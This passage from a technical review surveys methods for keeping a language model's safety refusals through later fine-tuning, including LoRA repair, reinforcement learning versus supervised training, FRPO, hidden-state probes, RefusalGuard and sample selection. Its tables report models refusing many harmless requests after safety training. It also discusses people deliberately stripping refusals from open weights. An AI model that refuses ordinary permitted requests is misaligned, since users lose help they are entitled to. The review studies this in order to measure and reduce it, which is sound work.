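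Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's success to the adapter working in directions the original weights barely use, not to small weight changes. In most layers, LoRA moved the weights further than full training did, yet it changed the hidden states for ordinary requests less. They compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with those of the original matrix. The largest overlap, where 1 is complete agreement, was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. But two random directions in 4,096 dimensions overlap by only about 0.016, so a low overlap is roughly what chance would give. Eight directions are also a tiny part of a weight matrix, and much of a model's skill may lie in the rest.

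The number of dimensions poorly explains the conflict between the two studies. MT-Bench scores hardly changed in Llama or Qwen, even though the benchmark measures conversation and instruction following, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman consider too simple to survive. The studies also disagree about rank. In the linear model, spare rank reduces capability, but Mou and colleagues found that very low ranks reduced capability slightly more than higher ranks did, and that very high ranks weakened safety. Their best rank for a 14-billion-parameter model was 16.

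Model size and the strength of training seem more likely causes. Mou and colleagues tested no model smaller than 7 billion parameters, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model may have less capacity for a new behaviour. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also used a learning rate five times as high. With α at 16, their usual rank of 1 multiplies the adapter's output by 16, while the rank of 8 that Mou and colleagues mostly used multiplies it by 2. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's training answers all followed one stock pattern, whereas GPT-4's answers varied. Running Mou and colleagues' gentler training on the small Qwen model would show which of these differences matters. Until then, the clinic has more reason to rely on Mou and colleagues' results, because their models are closer to its own.

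### Reinforcement learning against supervised training

Reinforcement learning might preserve more capability than supervised training, because the model learns from its own answers instead of imitating someone else's. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) tested this on two reasoning models with REINFORCE++, an algorithm that keeps PPO's clipping and KL penalty but, like GRPO, needs no value model. The prompts came from STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety examples with written-out reasoning, which was also used for supervised training.

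In the table, AttaQ is a safety score from 0 to 1 that a reward model assigns, and AIR-Bench is the share of risky requests the model refuses, as judged by GPT-4o. The last column averages scores on GPQA, two years of AIME and another mathematics test.

| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, before | 0.37 | 26% | 54.5% |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 41% | 50.6% |
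| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 59% | 54.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 66% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, before | 0.73 | 40% | 67.7% |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 43% | 59.9% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 51% | 68.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 58% | 68.5% |

Reinforcement learning did better on both counts, but supervised training on STAR-1 did not lower the average capability score either. The choice of training examples mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. Each year's AIME set has only 30 problems, so leads of about a point in the average are unreliable.

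Jia and colleagues argue that supervised training makes a model explore fewer lines of thought. As evidence, they measured the DeepSeek model's uncertainty about its next word at points of reflection such as "wait" or "hmm". On AIME problems, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after supervised training, but only to 3.00 after reinforcement learning. Even so, the supervised model solved slightly more AIME 2024 problems than the original.

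The method needs a good reward but no example answers. Jia and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2, a ready-made 8-billion-parameter reward model, which would add 16 GB to the memory needed for a repair with adapters. They point out that its biases and gaps may affect the result. Their safety tests can't show whether the reward model is biased toward refusals, because AIR-Bench gives a higher score to a model that refuses more.

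The advantage shrinks when the reward is based only on whether each response is safe. Yichen Sun and colleagues trained the same DeepSeek model this way with PPO and GRPO, and average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 62.1% and 61.8% respectively. Supervised training on STAR-1 gave 61.5%. Skywork's reward may have protected reasoning because it also favours answers that are good in other respects.

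The full method of Yichen Sun and colleagues trains on reasoning problems alongside the harmful prompts and stops the two from pulling against each other. If the safety gradient g_s points partly against the reasoning gradient g_r, the program removes the opposing part:

corrected g_s = g_s − (g_s·g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

Suppose the safety gradient g_s is (1, −1) and the reasoning gradient g_r is (0, 2). Their dot product is −2 and ‖g_r‖² is 4, so the corrected gradient is (1, 0), which still improves safety but no longer undoes progress on reasoning. The method kept accuracy at 64.8% and raised the average safety score from 44% to 93%. The repair is not cheap, though, because it ran on eight H200 GPUs and used GPT-4o to grade the answers on several criteria.

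### Measured rates of needless refusal

Over-refusal is often a bigger problem than lost capability. Yichen Sun and colleagues measured it on several safety-trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using three sets of harmless prompts that look suspicious. SafeChain, R1-Act and RealSafe-R1 are supervised methods, like STAR-1. The last column shows the average share of safe responses on two sets of harmful prompts.

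| Safety training | XSTest refused | OKTest refused | FalseReject refused | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 8% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 0% | 0% | 6% | 59.3% |
| R1-Act | 39% | 35% | 73% | 78.8% |
| STAR-1 | 30% | 24% | 51% | 94.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 61% | 44% | 89% | 97.1% |
| SAVeR², no harmless prompts | 42% | 36% | 65% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR², with harmless prompts | 10% | 18% | 39% | 96.1% |

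Every method that made the model reasonably safe also made it refuse many harmless requests. Adding harmless prompts to the SAVeR² training cut the refusal rate on XSTest from 42% to 10% but reduced safety by about three points. The added prompts came from FalseReject, so some of the drop in the FalseReject rate may come from training on similar prompts, but the other two refusal rates also fell.

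Even a small repair can cause many needless refusals. Xie and colleagues repaired s1.1-7B, a model descended from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Reasoning training had lowered its share of safe answers from 82.8% to 38.3%, so it is a fairly close match for the clinic's chatbot, which also lost refusals through harmless training. Full fine-tuning on ten examples raised the share to between 88% and 98%, depending on the source of the examples. Before the repair, the model refused none of the harmless XSTest prompts. Afterward, it refused 48% of them when the examples came from Huang and colleagues' set, 56% with R1-Act and 70% with STAR-1.

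Training on more refusals did not prevent needless ones. After training on 1,000 examples from Huang and colleagues' set, the model refused 50% of the harmless prompts. With all 959 examples from R1-Act, it refused only 19%, probably because that set includes harmless requests and trains the model to judge each request before answering. The ten R1-Act examples were all harmful requests, as were the examples in the small repairs by Guo and colleagues and by Jiawen Zhang and colleagues.

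Adding ordinary instructions to safety training only weakly protects against needless refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* repeated the method of Bianchi and colleagues with 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 refusals, and the models still refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that look harmful. Refusals of these prompts rose together with refusals of harmful ones throughout training. The paper's explanation is that training on one prompt changes the answer to another roughly in proportion to how similar their gradients are. The gradient for "How to kill a Python process" is close to that of a real threat, but the gradient for a soup recipe request is not, so adding recipes does little to correct the error. The harmless prompts in a safety training set should therefore resemble the harmful ones.

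*DataRx* (2026) mixed increasing proportions of safety data into GSM8K training for Llama, Qwen and Mistral chat models. As the proportion rose, the models generally gave fewer harmful answers but refused more XSTest prompts. With one safety dataset, a few examples were enough, and adding more sometimes made the model answer more harmful requests.

Refusal rates from different studies are hard to compare because they also depend on the judge. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) scored one model's responses to the harmful prompts in XSTest twice. Matching their opening words classified 53.5% as refusals, while WildGuard, a judge model, classified 97.5% as refusals. The model belongs to a different family, which doesn't write strictly from left to right, but a keyword count could miss refusals from any chatbot that declines in unusual words.

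Many repair studies did not measure over-refusal, including *The Art of (Mis)alignment* and those by Guo and colleagues, Jiawen Zhang and colleagues, Sidahmed and colleagues, Xue and Mirzasoleiman, and Jia and colleagues. Mou and colleagues noticed over-refusal when reading outputs but did not measure its rate.

*Safety for Whom?* uses 1,539 matched pairs of requests, one that a model should refuse and one that it should answer, and reports the refusal rate for each side separately. A clinic could use the same method by writing fifty pairs about overdoses, poisons and self-harm in an afternoon and running them before and after the repair.

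## Whether repaired safety survives the next fine-tuning

A clinic that has repaired its chatbot will probably tune it again when treatment guidelines change. If it publishes the model, other people will tune it too. Most of them will be trying to improve it at some task and will lose refusals by accident, as the clinic did. A few will try to remove the refusals. The two cases need to be considered separately, because a method that slows accidental loss may do nothing against deliberate removal.

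Ordinary safety training often fails even with the first group. Guo and colleagues' extra-aligned and DPO-aligned models lost most of their refusals after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless instructions. Repeated damage and repair with ORPO worked less well each round. Neither experiment tested a repaired chatbot after further harmless fine-tuning, so the closest evidence comes from safety-trained models in general.

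### How the later training method changes the damage

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters separately on mathematics and programming problems. They used either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with checkable rewards, where a program rather than a reward model marks each answer right or wrong. They scored the models before and after training on 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, bias and acceptance of being shut down.

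Supervised training shifted the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, and reinforcement learning by 1.53. In a statistical test with a five-point margin, 18 of the 60 combinations of model and aspect counted as shifted after supervised training, compared with 3 after reinforcement learning.

The averages ignore the direction of each change, so a gain of five points and a loss of five points average to five. After supervised training, 28 of the 60 scores improved and 30 got worse, so the 4.96 points don't mean that the models became five points less safe. But individual changes ranged from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 18, and the largest were in safety and attitudes to human control.

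Part of the difference may come from the KL penalty that reinforcement learning usually includes. Elcock and colleagues tested the penalty separately by adding it to supervised training:

loss = supervised loss + β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

On the two 3-billion-parameter models, the average shift in scores fell from 4.68 points without the penalty to 4.26 with a penalty weight (β) of 0.05, 3.80 at 0.1 and 2.29 at 0.5. The penalty pulls every score back towards its starting value, so it also undoes improvements. Stopping training early is unlikely to work as well as the penalty, since much of the shift comes early. In one model, instruction-following had dropped by 7.4 points at the first saved checkpoint and by 11.8 at the end.

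The supervised runs updated all the weights, and LoRA might have shifted the scores less. Reinforcement learning of this kind also needs answers that a program can check. A clinic could use it for multiple-choice medical questions but hardly for summaries of consultations.

### Safety training that allows for later tuning

The clinic can choose its own safety training but not how strangers will train its model. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) changes the objective of reinforcement learning so that safety should survive modest changes of any kind to the model. Ordinary RLHF maximises the model's average reward at the end of training, but two models that score equally well at that point can behave very differently after a small change to their weights.

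Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), treats later fine-tuning as a move from the trained policy π to some other policy Q. It assumes only that Q stays close to π, with an average KL divergence of at most ρ. FRPO then looks for the π that maximises

J = min over Q of E_Q[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the worst policy within that distance, regardless of what data or algorithm would produce it. The second is the usual KL penalty. Because the limit ρ applies to the average over prompts, Q may change a lot on some prompts if it changes little on others.

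Trying every possible Q would be hopeless, but the worst one has a known form, much as the best policy does in the derivation of DPO:

Q(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) exp(−r(x, y)/λ)

This policy gives the same answers as π but makes the low-reward ones more common. The constant λ takes over the role of ρ, and a smaller λ corresponds to a larger move. Substituting this Q into the objective gives

J = −λ E[log E_π[exp(−r(x, y)/λ)]] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

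where the outer average runs over prompts and the inner one over the model's own answers.

Suppose one version of the clinic's chatbot always gives a mediocre refusal, which has a reward of 0.85. Another version gives a perfect refusal, with a reward of 1, 90% of the time and a harmful answer, with a reward of 0, the other 10%. Ordinary RLHF would select the second version because its average reward is higher, at 0.90. With λ at 0.2, the first term of the new objective is still 0.85 for the first version but only 0.45 for the second, whose worst nearby policy gives the harmful answer 94% of the time.

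When λ is large, the first term is roughly

average reward − variance of the reward/(2λ)

so FRPO gives up a little average reward for more consistent answers. As λ grows without limit, the variance term vanishes and FRPO becomes GRPO.

The training loop is also GRPO's, except that the researchers don't divide the advantages Aᵢ by the group's standard deviation. Leaving aside clipping and a correction for the small group, FRPO then weights each answer by

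λ(1 − exp(−Aᵢ/λ)/m)

where m is the group's average of exp(−A/λ). A negative weight makes an answer less likely. The table shows the weight on each harmful answer when refusals earn 1 and harmful answers earn 0.

| Harmful answers among eight | GRPO | FRPO, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.88 | −1.33 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| 7 | −0.13 | −0.03 |

FRPO pushes hardest against harmful answers that have become rare, the ones a later fine-tuning could bring back. It pushes weakly when most answers are harmful and, like GRPO, provides no training signal when all of them are. It therefore seems better suited to finishing a repair than to starting one on a badly damaged chatbot.

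### What FRPO preserved

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained an early Mistral chat model and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Neither model refuses very reliably, so the experiment is fairly similar to a repair. They used rank-64 LoRA adapters, 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones chosen to discourage over-refusal. The reward for harmful prompts combined OpenAI's moderation filter with the StrongREJECT judge, and a ready-made reward model scored helpfulness on the harmless prompts. FRPO needs no more computation than GRPO, but the researchers ran both on eight H200 GPUs, far more than a small owner would have.

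The GRPO and FRPO versions were about equally safe when safety training ended. The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights on Alpaca or GSM8K. The FRPO versions still became less safe, but more slowly than the GRPO versions. They kept more of their refusals on HarmBench and had lower StrongREJECT scores, and their advantage was larger for Mistral after GSM8K. The paper reports these safety results only in graphs, so it's hard to say how many harmful answers FRPO would prevent.

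After tuning on GSM8K, the FRPO version of Mistral solved 56.2% of the problems and the GRPO version 55.5%, so FRPO did not protect safety simply by making the model learn less. In 48 further runs on Mistral that varied the dataset, the learning rate and the use of LoRA, FRPO again preserved safety better.

The clearest results come from a test of mathematics, not safety. A model trained with GRPO and one trained with FRPO both solved 73.0% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition problems. After LoRA fine-tuning on programming, the GRPO model solved 42.3% and the FRPO model (λ = 2) solved 64.5%. Their programming scores were almost identical, at 62.5% and 62.4%. Refusals may not behave like mathematical skill, but the result makes the proposed explanation for why FRPO works more plausible.

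One reason for caution about the safety results is that the later fine-tuning was gentle. The learning rate on Alpaca was 10⁻⁶, a twentieth of the rate at which Qi and colleagues damaged Llama 2's safety. Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that harsher training makes a model useless, because helpfulness collapsed in all their models once the KL divergence passed about 0.3 per token (a word or part of a word). But many owners follow standard recipes with higher learning rates and are satisfied with the result.

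In theory, the best λ is near the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2ρ). With a standard deviation of 0.07 and ρ between 0.02 and 0.3, this gives 0.09 to 0.35, which includes the 0.2 that worked best. But the derivation uses ρ for whole answers, while the measured values are per token. The divergence of a 100-token answer is about 100 times as large, so the agreement may be partly luck. The researchers also picked 0.2 after looking at models tuned on Alpaca, so GSM8K is the fairer test.

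Too much protection can make a model hard to fine-tune for new tasks. TAR, an older method in the comparison, simulates hostile fine-tuning during safety training. The TAR model resisted later training so strongly that it fitted new data poorly, and its helpfulness collapsed after tuning on GSM8K. FRPO has a milder version of the same trade-off. When the researchers later trained their FRPO models for helpfulness with reinforcement learning, lower values of λ preserved more safety but gave slightly smaller gains in helpfulness.

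### Signs of harm that outlast the refusals

Deep alignment also aims to make refusals more robust, by training a model to stop even after it has begun a harmful answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested how well this training lasts in Gemma 2 9B by supplying the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer and checking whether the model refused to continue. The deeply aligned model refused about 90% of the time before fine-tuning and 10% of the time after only 50 LoRA updates on Alpaca.

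The model's hidden states still indicated when an answer was harmful. In chat models, a fixed marker precedes each of the model's replies. The researchers inserted this marker in the middle of an answer and passed the resulting hidden state to a linear probe trained on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations. Even after 1,000 fine-tuning updates on Alpaca, the probe flagged more than 99% of the harmful answers. This supports the view of Guo and colleagues that fine-tuned models still recognise harm.

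A clinic that runs its own chatbot could use such a probe to stop harmful answers as the model writes them. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds and a few megabytes of memory. With Gemma 2 9B, the probe wrongly stopped 0.4% of the answers to harmless XSTest prompts, a far lower rate than most repairs that change a model's weights. The model may output a few harmful words before the probe stops it. Because the probe isn't part of the model's weights, someone who downloads the chatbot can leave it out.

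### Protecting refusals during the later tuning

Someone who is about to tune a safe model, and wants it to stay safe, has more options. One is *RefusalGuard*, which freezes the model and trains small modules that edit its hidden states. Before training, it finds a few directions in the aligned model's hidden states that are associated with refusal. It then minimises

loss = task loss + λ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

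where h is the hidden state before an edit, h′ is the state after it, and P keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions. If the refusal direction is (1, 0), an edit of (0.3, 0.4) has a penalised part of 0.3 and adds 0.09λ to the loss. An edit of (0, 0.5) is just as large but adds nothing.

The table compares this with ordinary LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B after training on harmless data. MedQA consists of medical exam questions, and OpenOrca is a general instruction set. The harmful-response rates cover three sets of harmful requests.

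| Training data | LoRA, harmful | *RefusalGuard*, harmful | LoRA, accuracy | *RefusalGuard*, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34–39% | 3.5–5.0% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| MedQA | 33–38% | 4.0–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| OpenOrca | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

For a clinic, that much safety would be worth losing about two points of accuracy. The benefit may be smaller in practice, though, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues found little damage with the same model and GSM8K. Some of the paper's numbers are also odd. It defines exact match as stricter than accuracy, yet both methods score higher on exact match than on accuracy for GSM8K. In a separate series of runs, values of λ that the paper recommends left harmful-response rates of 9% to 12%, and it doesn't explain why these are higher than the rates in the table.

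In that series, editing hidden states without the penalty raised the harmful-response rate from 7% to 41%, so the choice of modules gave no protection by itself. With λ at 0.5, the rate stayed at 7%, but the usefulness score fell from 78.1% to 74.9%.

Another option is to leave the training method alone and drop some of the data. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that the examples with the largest gradients did the most damage to safety. For each batch, their method

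1. computes the loss on every example and discards those more than one standard deviation from the average
2. measures the length of the gradient for each remaining example
3. trains on the examples closest to the median length, keeping a fifth of the original batch.

The experiment used three chat models, each tuned with LoRA on four datasets in a row: Dolly, GSM8K, medical exam questions and a reading test. This setup is the closest to a chatbot that its owner keeps updating. The table gives harmful-response rates on AdvBench, averaged over the stages of training and three runs. O-LoRA trains each new adapter in directions at right angles to those of the earlier adapters.

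| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random fifth | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Medium gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Training on a random fifth of the examples also helped, so part of the improvement comes from using less data, but the choice of examples clearly matters more. With medium-gradient examples, average task scores were as good as or better than with all the examples for Qwen, and practically unchanged for Llama. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients lowered scores by another 0.8 to 1.9 points. Selecting examples adds 51% to the computation. The rates also varied widely between stages, so an owner could still end up with an unsafe version at some point in the sequence.

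The large gradients came mostly from examples with very short answers, which averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the medium group. An aligned chatbot tends to write at length and gives a bare label such as "sports" a low probability, so training on that label changes the weights a lot. Keeping these examples but limiting the size of the gradients hardly helped, with a rate of 31.2% for Qwen 2.5. In *DataShield*, by contrast, open-ended questions with long answers did the most damage, so an owner can't yet judge a dataset's risk from the length of its answers.

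The KL penalty's poor result also seems to contradict Elcock and colleagues' findings. The penalty may have been too weak, since a β of 0.05 barely helped in their experiments either. They also measured shifts in 15 kinds of behaviour, and a penalty could keep most of those steady while refusals still declined. A penalty computed only on the new task's prompts would not directly measure how the model responds to harmful requests.

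### Who has to cooperate

KL penalties, *RefusalGuard* and sample selection protect a model only if the person who fine-tunes it next applies them. Someone who downloads the clinic's chatbot and runs a standard fine-tuning script doesn't get these protections, however carefully the clinic prepared the model. That person may not know that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety, and even someone who does has a reason to skip the protections, because they require extra computing or reduce accuracy. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could build them into its service, but it can't impose them on people who train at home.

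FRPO is more useful for a published model because its effect is already in the weights, which is Sabbaghi and colleagues' main argument for it. Their results improved when the later training data also included safe answers to 5% of the original safety prompts, but including those answers again depends on the later user.

The clinic hardly needs a lasting repair for its own copy of the model, because training on a few example refusals takes minutes and can be the final step of every update. The clinic can then test the new version for both harmful answers and needless refusals before patients use it. Training a new safety adapter each time avoids adding one repair on top of another.

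No repair can guarantee that a model will keep its refusals when someone wants to remove them, because anyone who controls the model's weights can change them. *Any-Depth Alignment* acknowledges that this is true of all alignment methods.

Alignment after fine-tuning can therefore keep a copy of an open model safe if its owner repairs and retests it after every change, but current evidence doesn't show that it keeps other copies safe. For those, the evidence supports at most the claim that some kinds of safety training slow the accidental loss of safety. A clinic that publishes its chatbot could help careful users repeat the repair after their own tuning by releasing the safety adapter, refusal examples and test prompts with the model.
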